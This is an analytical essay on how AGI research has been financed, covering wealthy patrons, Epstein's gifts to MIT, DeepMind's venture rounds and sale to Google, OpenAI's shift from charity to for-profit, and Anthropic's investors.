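Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen first backed AI built on hand-coded knowledge. In the 2000s he paid for Project Halo, in which experts translated parts of science textbooks into a formal language so that a program could answer exam questions. He founded the Allen Institute for AI in 2014, and in 2018 he promised it $125 million over three years, partly for research on common sense. He died that October. His estate continued to support the institute, which moved on to deep learning and now builds language models with openly published data and code. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to that work. The institute was able to continue after Allen's death partly because its staff were free to drop his original approach.

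John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, began working on AGI at home in 2019, at his own expense. In 2022 he raised $20 million from investors for a company, Keen Technologies. He said he could have provided the money himself, but he thought that being responsible for other people's money would make him more disciplined. Keen works on reinforcement learning, with the researcher Richard Sutton as a partner. In 2025 Carmack demonstrated a robot that watched an old Atari game through a camera and learned to play it with a physical joystick. He deliberately chose a small problem, since a physical machine has to handle delays and faulty readings that a simulation can leave out.

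The largest of these commitments comes from Jed McCaleb, who helped create the cryptocurrency networks Ripple and Stellar. His nonprofit, the Astera Institute, will spend over $1 billion in the coming decade on brain-inspired AGI designs, according to *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026). Dileep George, who leads this work, previously pursued brain-inspired AI at Hawkins's Numenta, at his own company Vicarious, and at Google DeepMind. Two months before announcing his appointment, Astera promised at least $600 million for research on how the brain works (*Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program*, Astera Institute, 2025). Scientists in that program record the neural activity of mice as they carry out tasks, and hope to turn what they find into new AI designs.

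McCaleb argues that nearly all AI research concentrates on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, so money for anything else should achieve more. Astera Institute adds that risky, slow or unpopular work tends to attract neither public funding nor private investment. Both points are reasonable, but they apply equally to every neglected approach, including bad ones, so they do not explain why the brain should come first. McCaleb has also backed more conventional work. He was the largest investor in a $20 million round for the company now called Imbue, and Astera then led a $200 million round that valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Threshold's *AI research lab Imbue nabs $200 million to build AI 'agents'*.

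The AGI pledge is about $100 million a year. Coinlive reports that George wants 30 researchers by the end of 2026 and plans to share their findings publicly. At that size, the pledge would provide more than $3 million a year per researcher, compared with about £38,000 per person at the Gatsby unit in London, so the laboratory must be planning to grow or to spend heavily on computing and equipment. Coinlive also puts McCaleb's cryptocurrency fortune at $3.9 billion. The two pledges together equal about 41% of that fortune, and would take all of it if its value fell by 59%. McCaleb runs the AGI and neuroscience work himself, so the ten-year commitment is largely a promise to his own organisation, and he could revise it.

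| Patron | Approach at the start | Money | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Hawkins | Brain modelling | Amount not published | Work continues in a separate nonprofit |
| Paul Allen | Hand-coded knowledge | $125 million promised in 2018, besides earlier gifts | Institute has outlived him and builds open language models |
| John Carmack | Reinforcement learning | His own time and money, then $20 million from investors | Small company doing basic research |
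| Jed McCaleb | Designs inspired by the brain | Over $1 billion in ten years, plus at least $600 million for neuroscience | New laboratory, still hiring |

These four patrons supported three broad approaches, and none of them began with large language models. A review panel would probably have funded a narrower range. But all four patrons came from computing, and each backed a theory that a technically minded person could find convincing without years of training in the field.

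### Jeffrey Epstein's gifts

Recipients also take on a donor's reputation. The financier Jeffrey Epstein, who pleaded guilty in 2008 to sex offences involving a minor, liked to fund well-known scientists. An inquiry by the law firm Goodwin Procter, published by MIT in January 2020, found that he had made ten gifts totalling $850,000 to the university between 2002 and 2017. The first was $100,000 for the research of Marvin Minsky, an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop. The other nine, made after the conviction, went to the MIT Media Lab ($525,000) and the physicist and engineer Seth Lloyd ($225,000). The New York Times reported in 2019 that Epstein's foundation had also given $100,000 towards Goertzel's salary.

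Three MIT vice-presidents learned in 2013 of Jeffrey Epstein's gifts to the Media Lab and of his conviction. The university had no policy on controversial donors, so they allowed further gifts on the informal understanding that these would be small and unpublicised. The New Yorker described the arrangement in September 2019, and the secrecy made the damage worse. The lab's director, Joichi Ito, resigned the next day, and MIT promised to give a sum equal to the gifts to charities for survivors of sexual abuse.

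The gifts MIT accepted from Jeffrey Epstein after his conviction were a tiny part of its budget, and the university could have refused them without closing anything. A five-person project with one willing donor would find it harder to refuse, and is less likely to have someone assigned to check the donor's past. A simple precaution is to accept only gifts that the project would be willing to announce. This excludes some honest donors who want privacy, perhaps including the Ethereum investors who have kept MIRI going.

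### Depending on one patron

Projects usually protect themselves against losing a donor by having several, but this suits some projects much better than others. Suppose each donor has a 15% chance of stopping each year, and those who stop never return. A project with one donor then has a 20% chance of still having its money after ten years. If three independent donors each pay a third of the budget, there is a 48% chance that at least one is still paying after ten years, but a less than 1% chance that all three are.

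A group of theorists can lose two thirds of its income and carry on with fewer people, but a project to build a cognitive architecture may not survive losing even one third, because the architecture does nothing useful until most of its parts work together. Such a project might do better with a single committed patron, despite the risk of relying on one, unless it can replace donors as they leave. Donors who made their money in the same way also tend to lose it together. MIRI has had at least four large donors whose wealth came from Ethereum, and a fall in Ethereum's price would hurt all of them at once.

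The most reliable remedy is to pay in advance. A donor who wants to guarantee $1 million a year indefinitely could give a $25 million endowment, if the recipient spends 4% of it each year. Few people will do that for an untried design, and a project with a permanent income can continue long after its approach has failed. Funding a fixed term of five or ten years, paid at the start, would be cheaper and still give researchers time to work. The donor would have to accept that the recipient might change direction, or agree with the recipient in writing beforehand on what happens if it does.

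None of this improves the patron's first decision. Someone can be good at choosing or building companies without understanding how intelligence works, and people who hope for a rich person's money have little reason to point this out. Employees of a patron with a favourite theory have even less reason to do so. Carmack took money from investors partly to address this problem, since they could ask questions that his staff might not. Unlike donors, though, they expected a return.

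## Venture capital and the case of DeepMind

The partners who run a venture capital fund raise its money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments. They buy shares during the fund's first few years, then try to sell them, and usually keep about a fifth of the profit. A fund usually has a limit of ten years, though its rules may allow three more if sales are slow.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the London company DeepMind. It sold shares to investors in three rounds without ever having a product, and Google bought it in January 2014. British companies have to file accounts and lists of shareholders with a public register, so anyone can check many of the later claims about DeepMind's finances.

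### How a venture fund chooses

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 investors at 681 firms. Their 2016 working paper of the same title gives more detail. The sampled firms were probably more successful than average, partly because many respondents came from three leading business schools.

The average venture capital firm screens 200 companies a year and invests in four, according to a summary by Gornall (2019). More than half of the deals come through people the investors already know, and only about 10% begin when a company's managers approach the firm. Before investing, a firm spends an average of 118 hours on checks and calls ten references. In that time, about three working weeks, it can learn a lot about the founders but can rarely settle a scientific question.

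Most investors also say they care about the founders. Of the firms surveyed, 95% called the management team an important factor and 47% called it the most important. Another 37% put an aspect of the business first, such as the product, the market or the business model. Early-stage funds were more likely than late-stage funds to put the team first.

Like grants to named scientists, this emphasis suits a funder who cannot judge a design for AGI. But it does little to help the funder choose between approaches, because two able teams with incompatible theories will look equally good.

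The survey also provides little evidence that choosing by team works. Investors named the team as a cause of both their successes (96% of respondents) and their failures (92%), so their answers are not much help in predicting which companies will succeed. They were also describing their own habits, and nobody compared the companies they chose with those they turned down.

Many of their decisions involve little calculation. Almost half of the investors said they often made gut decisions, and 31% of the early-stage funds did not forecast companies' cash flows. Detailed forecasts would often have been wrong anyway, since the investors reported that fewer than 30% of the companies they backed met projections.

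A venture fund can make many bad investments and still profit, because a few successes cover the losses. Gompers and colleagues found that about a quarter of investments lose money and almost a tenth return ten times their cost. Suppose a fund puts equal sums into twenty companies. Five return nothing, thirteen return one and a half times the stake, and two return ten times. The fund nearly doubles its money, and about half of the proceeds come from the two winners. If those two had also returned nothing, the fund would have made a small loss. A partner therefore has good reason to ask how much a company could be worth if it succeeds, even when it will probably fail.

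### Why a project without a product seldom fits

By that reasoning, an AGI project should appeal to venture funds, since an investor can lose only the stake but could gain an enormous amount. Suppose a fund pays $2 million for a fifth of a company, and later rounds reduce its holding to a tenth. The partners think the company has a one in twenty chance of succeeding, and they want to triple their money on average. A success then has to bring the fund $120 million, so the company has to sell for $1.2 billion. Founders who expect to build a machine that can do any intellectual task can easily promise more than that.

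The harder problem is how long an AGI project may take. Investors in the survey who set a target rate of return wanted 31% a year on average, though some probably apply that figure only to cases where the company succeeds. At that rate, an investment has to return 15 times its cost after ten years. A fund that invests in its third year has only seven years left, or ten with extensions. An AGI project that needs fifteen years is therefore a poor investment for the fund even if it eventually works, unless someone buys the fund's shares earlier.

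A company without revenue also has to raise more money every year or two, and each new group of investors wants signs of progress. Drug companies have the same long wait for a product, but they can show clinical trial results, which outsiders know how to interpret. This may be why healthcare specialists were the one group in the survey that did not clearly put the team first. An AGI project has no agreed equivalent of a trial, so its later investors may know little more than its first ones did, while paying a much higher price.

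Selling the company to a larger one can avoid both problems. Investors in the survey said about three quarters of their successful sales were acquisitions rather than stock-market listings. A buyer may want the researchers and what they have learned, and may be willing to wait much longer than a fund for a product. But founders cannot count on finding such a buyer, and other AGI companies that took outside investment, such as Webmind and Vicarious, did much worse for their investors than DeepMind.

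### The pitch to Peter Thiel

Much of the insider account of DeepMind's funding comes from Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for a biography, *The Infinity Machine* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Mallaby also spoke to rivals and to Suleyman, who had fallen out with Hassabis by then, but his account of the early fundraising seems to rely mainly on Hassabis's memory.

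Hassabis had raised money before. According to Mallaby's talk in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, he started a computer-games company, Elixir, soon after university. One London investor responded by offering him a job as a currency trader. Elixir's demonstration crashed at the industry's biggest festival, but Hassabis told such a good story that the game got funding anyway. He later ruined the company by demanding more advanced technology than his engineers could deliver.

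An investor who judged DeepMind by its team would have had to consider that Hassabis was exceptionally able and persuasive, but had already failed once by attempting too much. His persuasiveness helped DeepMind because a company that needs several rounds of funding has to keep convincing investors. It also made him harder to assess, since he could make a weak demonstration sound promising.

By 2010 Hassabis wanted money from Peter Thiel, already a donor to the Singularity Institute. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the institute's annual conference, mainly to get a minute with Thiel. Legg, who had published a proposal for funding AGI research the year before, knew people at the institute. He introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to millicosm's *Book Review*.

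Hassabis opened with chess rather than AI because Thiel had been a strong player. He talked about the bishop and the knight, which chess players value equally although they have different strengths. He had prepared for the meeting for a year, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). Thiel invited the founders back the next day, when they pitched the company. The chess conversation got them a proper hearing, but Thiel could not judge from it whether their approach would work.

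Thiel's main objection was to DeepMind's location in London. Hassabis later recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought the power of Silicon Valley "sort of mythical", according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Thiel wanted DeepMind to move there, which would also have made the company easier for him to monitor, but the founders persuaded him to let it stay. Google and Facebook both asked DeepMind to make the same move when they tried to buy it, but it remained in London.

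Mallaby says that Thiel paid $2 million for half of the company, a price Mallaby considers far too low, and that Hassabis accepted because he had "no plan B". Few other investors would consider a company whose first product was probably more than a decade away, and unpopular projects are likely to be cheap to invest in. According to *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's biography, Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so clearly contrarian.

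The money came from Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm, rather than from his foundation, so unlike his gifts to the Singularity Institute, it had to produce a return for the fund's investors. The investment was also larger than the total his foundation gave the institute over ten years.

### DeepMind's three rounds

The filings show that Mallaby's "half" is too high. According to DeepMind's 2012 annual return, investors in the first round, Series A, held 2,996,998 shares. They had paid £0.5714 per share, or £1.7 million in total, at a valuation of about £3.6 million. DeepMind's 2011 annual return lists three Founders Fund partnerships with 2,471,998 of those shares. They had paid about £1.4 million, which matches the $2.25 million Business Insider gives for Thiel's investment. Founders Fund then owned about 39% of the company, and all first-round investors together about 47%.

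Tomaso Poggio, an MIT neuroscientist who had worked with Hassabis, was one of the smaller investors, with shares worth £100,000. An expert who puts in that much of his own money gives other investors better evidence than one who only writes a reference. But Poggio already knew and liked Hassabis's work, so he was not an independent judge.

DeepMind issued shares in December 2010 and February 2011, according to Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. Hassabis remembers Thiel deciding to invest at their first meeting, but the legal work evidently took months longer. In the second round, between December 2011 and March 2012, investors bought 4,198,594 shares at £3.5237 each, paying £14.8 million at a valuation of about £37 million. The company still had nothing to sell, but its share price had risen sixfold in about a year.

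DeepMind raised another £24.7 million in a third round, issuing shares on four dates between March and December 2013, according to Companies House records. The price per share can't be calculated from the total number of shares, because the founders' holdings also nearly doubled between 2011 and the sale, and nobody has shown what they paid for the extra shares.

The balance sheets show how quickly DeepMind spent the money. The first row of the table gives what the company had received for its shares above their tiny face value. The figures come from DeepMind's accounts for September 2011, December 2012 and December 2013, and the last two rows are calculated from these accounts. DeepMind was small enough that the law did not require an audit.

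| | September 2011 | December 2012 | December 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received for shares above face value | £1,986,176 | £16,715,682 | £41,399,286 |
| Accumulated losses | £293,373 | £2,300,696 | £8,860,704 |
| Cash | £1,851,390 | £13,735,999 | £31,986,975 |
| Average monthly loss since the previous date | £24,000 | £134,000 | £547,000 |
| How long the cash would last at that rate | 6 years | 8½ years | 5 years |

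DeepMind was cautious with its investors' money. In a little over three years it lost less than £9 million, and when Google bought it, more than three quarters of what it had raised was still in the bank. But its monthly loss in 2013 was four times as high as in the previous period.

Luke Nosek of Founders Fund joined DeepMind's board after the first round. Directors see the accounts and vote on large decisions such as hiring a chief executive or selling new shares, so a seat lets an investor follow a project much more closely than Thiel followed the Singularity Institute. Jaan Tallinn joined the board in January 2012. Tallinn has said that his fund invested in the second and third rounds but not the first, and ended up with about 1% of the company, though people often name him beside Thiel as one of its original backers. For a funder worried about what badly built AI might do, a board seat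 probably mattered more than the shares.

The filings don't quite support a DeepMind spokesperson's statement to the press that the founders "always held a board majority". Legg and Suleyman became directors only in January 2012, and DeepMind's *Audited Financial Statements* (2015) list six directors at the time of the sale, three of them founders. With half the seats, the founders would have needed extra voting rights to pass a proposal alone, but the outside investors could not have outvoted them on the board.

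### Thiel's refusal to invest more

By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing further. According to *Book review*, he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. His partners, whose fund had a deadline, had also been asking where the product was. In Mallaby's telling, Hassabis answered that he was working on the biggest invention in history and that it made no sense to ask for a product.

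The complaint about the price was reasonable. By Mallaby's figure, Google later paid £400 million, about £24 a share. First-round investors received more than 40 times what they had paid, but second-round investors received only about seven times. Anyone who paid still more in 2013 earned a lower multiple but waited less than a year for it.

"Too mainstream" is odder, and the reviewer calls it bizarre for 2012. But large technology companies were becoming interested in deep learning, especially after a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group won the main image-recognition contest that autumn. An investor who had bought DeepMind shares because nobody else wanted them had less reason to buy more once other people wanted them too. He may also have been right that the company would soon have to compete with much richer employers for researchers.

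An existing investor's refusal to join a new round can discourage newcomers, who have usually seen less of the company. The investors surveyed by Gompers and colleagues obtain the right to join a company's next round in 81% of their deals. After Thiel's refusal, Hassabis had to find other investors, but DeepMind still raised £24.7 million in 2013, more than in its first two rounds combined.

### The sale to Google

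Google had already tried to buy DeepMind in 2012, according to a Forbes report cited by MrWeb. By late 2013, DeepMind had at least two other bidders. Elon Musk, who held shares in the company, offered to buy it, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk lacked the computers needed for the work. Facebook offered more than Google did. Over dinner, Hassabis tested how much AI mattered to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those, so Hassabis concluded that AI would not get special treatment at Facebook.

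Google confirmed the purchase but not the price. MrWeb reported a price between $400 million and $500 million at the time, and Business Insider later reported more than $500 million. Pulse puts it at about $600 million, and Mallaby at £400 million, which he converts to $658 million. The figures may differ partly because of what each includes, such as payments to keep staff, but none of these sources gives a breakdown.

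The list of shareholders is more exact. DeepMind's 2014 annual return lists 16,406,358 shares, all of which changed hands on 17 March 2014. The table shows what the main known holdings would be worth at a price of $600 million if every share received the same amount.

| Shareholder | Shares | Part of the company | Value at $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
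| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | Not stated | About 1% | About $6 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |

Founders Fund held more of DeepMind than any one founder but less than the three together. Its shares were worth between $109 million and $180 million, depending on which reported price is used.

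The fund's return also depends on what it paid. It owned 2,018,489 more shares at the sale than after the first round, and since Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012, it probably bought them in the second round for about £7.1 million. Its total cost would then be £8.5 million, or roughly $13.6 million, and a sale at $600 million would have returned about twelve times that. About $90 million of the proceeds came from the first $2.25 million invested, and about $74 million came from the second, much larger purchase.

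In hindsight, the first investment required much less confidence in AGI than it seemed to. It returned 40 times the stake, so Founders Fund could have made seven such investments, lost everything on six, and still slightly exceeded the average multiple of 5.5 that investors in the survey require. Thiel needed only about a one-in-seven chance that a large company would want to buy DeepMind within a few years, whether or not he believed it would build AGI. The return is therefore good evidence that he recognised a valuable team early, but weak evidence that he could tell which approach leads to AGI. It is also one success among the fund's many investments, and people tell the story because it turned out well.

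### Why a company with £32 million in cash sold itself

At DeepMind's 2013 rate of spending, the £32 million would have lasted almost five years. If its losses had risen fourfold again in both 2014 and 2015, the money would have lasted only a little over a year. Hassabis would have been looking for a fourth round almost as soon as he had finished the third, at a higher valuation and still without a product.

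According to *Book review*, he disliked fundraising and resented the time it took from research, which was one reason he accepted a sale he was not enthusiastic about. He led the company's fundraising and directed its science, and a larger company could relieve him of the fundraising.

Computing power seems to have mattered more. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Google already owned huge data centres, while an independent DeepMind would have had to raise the money for computers from investors who were already asking about products. DeepMind could probably have paid researchers for several years with the £32 million, but it could not have bought anything close to what Google had.

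The sale also made the founders rich, which was a reason to accept it. Hassabis's shares were worth about $126 million, and they might have been worth nothing if he had stayed independent and failed. But he turned down a higher offer from Facebook, so price was not his only consideration.

DeepMind's later spending suggests how much money its research could use. In 2015 it spent £44.3 million on staff and lost £54.3 million. At that rate, the cash it held in December 2013 would have lasted seven months. DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2018) show a further loss of £302 million for 2017. These figures show that Google gave DeepMind a far larger budget than its investors had. They don't prove that an independent DeepMind would have run out of money, since it would have spent less if it had less.

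It is uncertain whether DeepMind could have got such a budget elsewhere. The reviewer of Mallaby's book points to OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that an independent laboratory could raise enough, though with difficulty. But both did so later, when deep learning had achieved much more and investors had seen what Google would pay for DeepMind. In 2013 Hassabis had neither advantage, and his best-known backer had just declined to keep investing.

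As a result of the sale, the three founders resigned from the board on 24 January 2014, along with the other three directors, Nosek, Tallinn and Bart Swanson. Three new directors took over the same day. DeepMind no longer had to persuade a new group of investors every year or two, but its budget now depended on a single company.

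## From donations to corporate capital: OpenAI, Anthropic and the new laboratories

Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google largely to use Google's computers. The sale alarmed Elon Musk, who feared that a single company would control AGI or lose control of it. In December 2015 he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight. OpenAI was a charity, and its founders expected donations to pay for it, but a little over a year later they concluded that donors could not cover its costs.

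### Why costs outgrew what donors would give

A neural network usually gets better when it has more adjustable numbers and trains on more data. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per adjustable number for every fragment of text in the training data. A network ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, therefore needs a hundred times as much computing. If the price of computing halves every two years and the developers take four years to scale up that far, their bill is still 25 times as high. The gains are fairly predictable but shrink as the network grows, so a laboratory that wants steady progress has to keep multiplying its spending.

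OpenAI's founders initially put ideas and people ahead of computing power. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk in an email, which OpenAI later published, that large computer clusters were well worth having but mattered less than ideas, which came from top people. Spending followed the same priorities. OpenAI paid Sutskever $1.9 million that year, and pay made up 59% of its costs, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. By 2018 pay had fallen to 26% of costs, while all other spending had risen from $4.6 million to $38.4 million in two years. Other spending includes rent and other overheads, but computing is the only part likely to have grown so fast.

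The table compares OpenAI's early budgets with later ones. Kahn (2020) took DeepMind's figure from British company accounts in *Inside big tech’s quest for human-level A.I*. Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to* (2026).

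| Laboratory and period | Spending | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2016 | $11.2 million | All costs |
| OpenAI, 2017 | $28.7 million | All costs |
| OpenAI, 2018 | $51.5 million | All costs |
| DeepMind, 2018 | $746 million | Administrative costs, including staff and computing |
| Anthropic, 2024 | About $2.4 billion | Computing and infrastructure only |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $7.33 billion | Computing and infrastructure only |
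| OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion | All costs |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Computing and infrastructure only |

The later figures overstate what outsiders had to supply, because they include the cost of serving paying customers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $20.9 billion, about 400 times its entire 2018 budget.

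OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015. That would have covered more than nineteen years of spending at the 2018 rate, but only about 17 days of the operating loss for 2025. If the need for outside money grew at a steady rate between 2018 and 2025, about 2.4-fold a year, the pledges would have run out in 2021 even if every donor had paid in full. With less money available, OpenAI would have increased its spending more slowly, but it would also have trained smaller models than its competitors.

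### What OpenAI's donors gave

OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure partly for appearances. In a reply to Musk's lawsuit that includes some of the founders' emails, OpenAI (2024) recalled that Greg Brockman and Sam Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless", and wrote that he would cover whatever others did not provide. The named donors included Musk, Altman, Brockman, Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. The announcement said that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

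Contributions rose from $13.8 million in 2016 to $33.2 million in 2017 and $49.9 million in 2018, then fell to $33.6 million in 2019, $2.7 million in 2020 and about $3,000 in 2021. They total $133.2 million, or 13% of the pledge. OpenAI says Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, which fits the filings. Musk says he gave $38 million, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Trial To Sam Altman*. Taken literally, his offer to cover the rest of the pledge would have cost him roughly $900 million.

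In 2017, Open Philanthropy, which also became the largest named donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. This was almost a quarter of everything donors gave OpenAI, but it would have covered only seven months of spending at the 2018 rate. The filings list the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, as an OpenAI director from 2017 to 2021, so he was on the board when OpenAI stopped depending on donors.

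In early 2017 OpenAI's founders estimated that the computing needed for AGI might cost billions of dollars a year. The two sides of the later lawsuit agree on this point. According to a passage in Musk's court filing that OpenAI has quoted, the founders feared in 2017 that AGI would cost more than a charity could raise.

OpenAI's founders disagreed about who should control the company that would raise the money. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and to be chief executive. He withheld his funding during the negotiations, and Hoffman paid for salaries and operations in the meantime. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and left the board in February 2018 when the others refused. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, so this account may be biased in its favor. But the charity's accounts show that its finances were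 fragile. At the end of 2018, its assets exceeded its debts by $2.2 million, equal to about 15 days of spending. That December, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately.

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

In March 2019 Altman announced a subsidiary of the charity that could sell stakes to investors. OpenAI said in its tax filing for that year that the purpose was to "rapidly scale investments in compute and talent". When it applied for charitable status three years earlier, it had told the American tax authority that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organisations and no role in developing commercial products, according to LEX 18's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

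The new company capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their stake, and the charity would get anything beyond that. A hundredfold return over ten years is 58% a year, far above the 31% that venture capitalists in the survey by Gompers and colleagues aimed for. The cap would reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, which was the case the founders designed it for.

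Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture firm Khosla Ventures invested first. In July 2019 Microsoft put in $1 billion, more than seven times what donors gave in OpenAI's whole history. Microsoft became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI agreed to rent computing only from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI's charity kept voting control and would own any AGI.

When a lab spends an investor's money on renting that investor's computers, the investment costs the investor less than its stated amount. Suppose OpenAI spent $800 million of Microsoft's $1 billion on Azure, and Azure's costs were half of what it charged. Microsoft would get $800 million back and spend $400 million providing the service, so its net outlay would be $600 million. The outlay would be lower still if some of the machines would otherwise have stood idle. Foundations and venture funds don't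 get this discount because they don't sell computing.

Microsoft could also profit without AGI. According to Kahn, it had fallen behind Google in AI research and worried that this would lose it researchers and cloud customers. Algorithms from Google's AI laboratories had already improved its search engine, translation and maps. One AI entrepreneur told Kahn that buying DeepMind was the best marketing money Google had ever spent.

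This may explain why expert doubts did not stop the investment. OpenAI was betting on ever larger networks, and Kahn found few researchers outside the company who agreed with it. The psychologist Gary Marcus saw no evidence that larger networks would suddenly acquire common sense. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked whether OpenAI had heard of diminishing returns. He was right that returns diminish, but the systems became useful enough to sell long before they stopped improving. A funder who had consulted those critics in 2019 would probably not have invested. Microsoft needed only to believe that larger networks would be useful in its products and attract customers to Azure, so its decision to invest is weak evidence that it had judged the route to AGI correctly.

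### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated social purpose against profit. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

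OpenAI was valued at $500 billion at the time, which made the foundation's shares worth about $130 billion, nearly a thousand times what donors had given. In exchange for the shares, the foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. This was a good trade if OpenAI becomes another very large company, but if it builds AGI and earns the profits its founders talked about in 2019, the foundation will have given up most of the money the caps were meant to reserve for it.

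Musk had sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he funded into a business that made them rich. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed all his claims. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he had understood the change only in 2023. OpenAI answered that someone so close to its early decisions should have known much sooner. Musk has said he will appeal.

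The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors, so it is still unclear how far a donor can hold a research charity to its original plan. But the case shows that donors may have little time to object. Thiel complained publicly about the Singularity Institute's change of direction roughly seven years after he noticed it, and a court would probably have ruled that he was too late.

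OpenAI has since relied much more on private capital. In November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and did not plan to list its shares before 2027, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn*.

### Anthropic's first investors

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021. They sold shares from the start rather than beginning as a charity, though Anthropic too is a public benefit corporation. In May, Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million, almost as much as OpenAI's donors had given in six years. It had no product and told investors it would focus on research for the time being.

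Jaan Tallinn, who had owned about 1% of DeepMind, led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Several were safety-minded funders, who pay for AI work because they fear what badly built AI would do. People in that circle still disagree about whether the money made AI safer. But investing solved one problem with the charitable model, because funders who get their money back can use it again instead of having to find more.

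Anthropic, which then had around 40 employees, raised $580 million in its second round, announced in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part. FTX supplied $500 million of it, when Anthropic's valuation was $3.4 billion, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024).

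FTX collapsed in November 2022. It had been spending its customers' deposits, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Anthropic kept the cash, and the shares passed to the people winding up FTX on behalf of its creditors. By then, later investment had diluted the stake to about 7.8% of the company, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares in two lots in 2024, both at $30 a share. Data Center Dynamics reported that about two dozen buyers paid roughly $880 million for the first two thirds, including $500 million from an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The rest sold for $452 million, mostly to funds, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. The sales raised about $1.33 billion for FTX's creditors from a stake that had cost $500 million.

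The administrators would have done far better by waiting. Even if later funding rounds had diluted the 7.8% stake to a third of its size, it would still have been worth about $33 billion when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. But they had a duty to repay customers, many of whom had already waited more than a year, and they could not have justified gambling on one AI company.

The FTX money was about 70% of what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. If FTX had failed a year earlier, Anthropic would have needed another investor willing to pay for expensive research at a company without revenue. It might have found one, but deep-learning laboratories were much harder to finance before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic had come to depend on a cryptocurrency fortune, as the Singularity Institute's successor had on its Ethereum donors.

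### Suppliers as investors

Large technology companies then took over as funders. In the autumn of 2023, Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion and Google promised up to $2 billion. By the time Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and together they had conditionally promised another $35 billion.

In return, Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing through 2036, about six times what Amazon has invested, and Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033, about five times what Google has invested. It owes these sums whether or not it uses the computers. Critics call such deals circular because the investors get their money back as payment for computing. The description is fair, but Anthropic does get the use of computers, and it earns most of its revenue by running its models on them. The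 greater danger is that its revenue will grow too slowly to cover the payments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that if the company misjudged its growth by a year, "then you go bankrupt".

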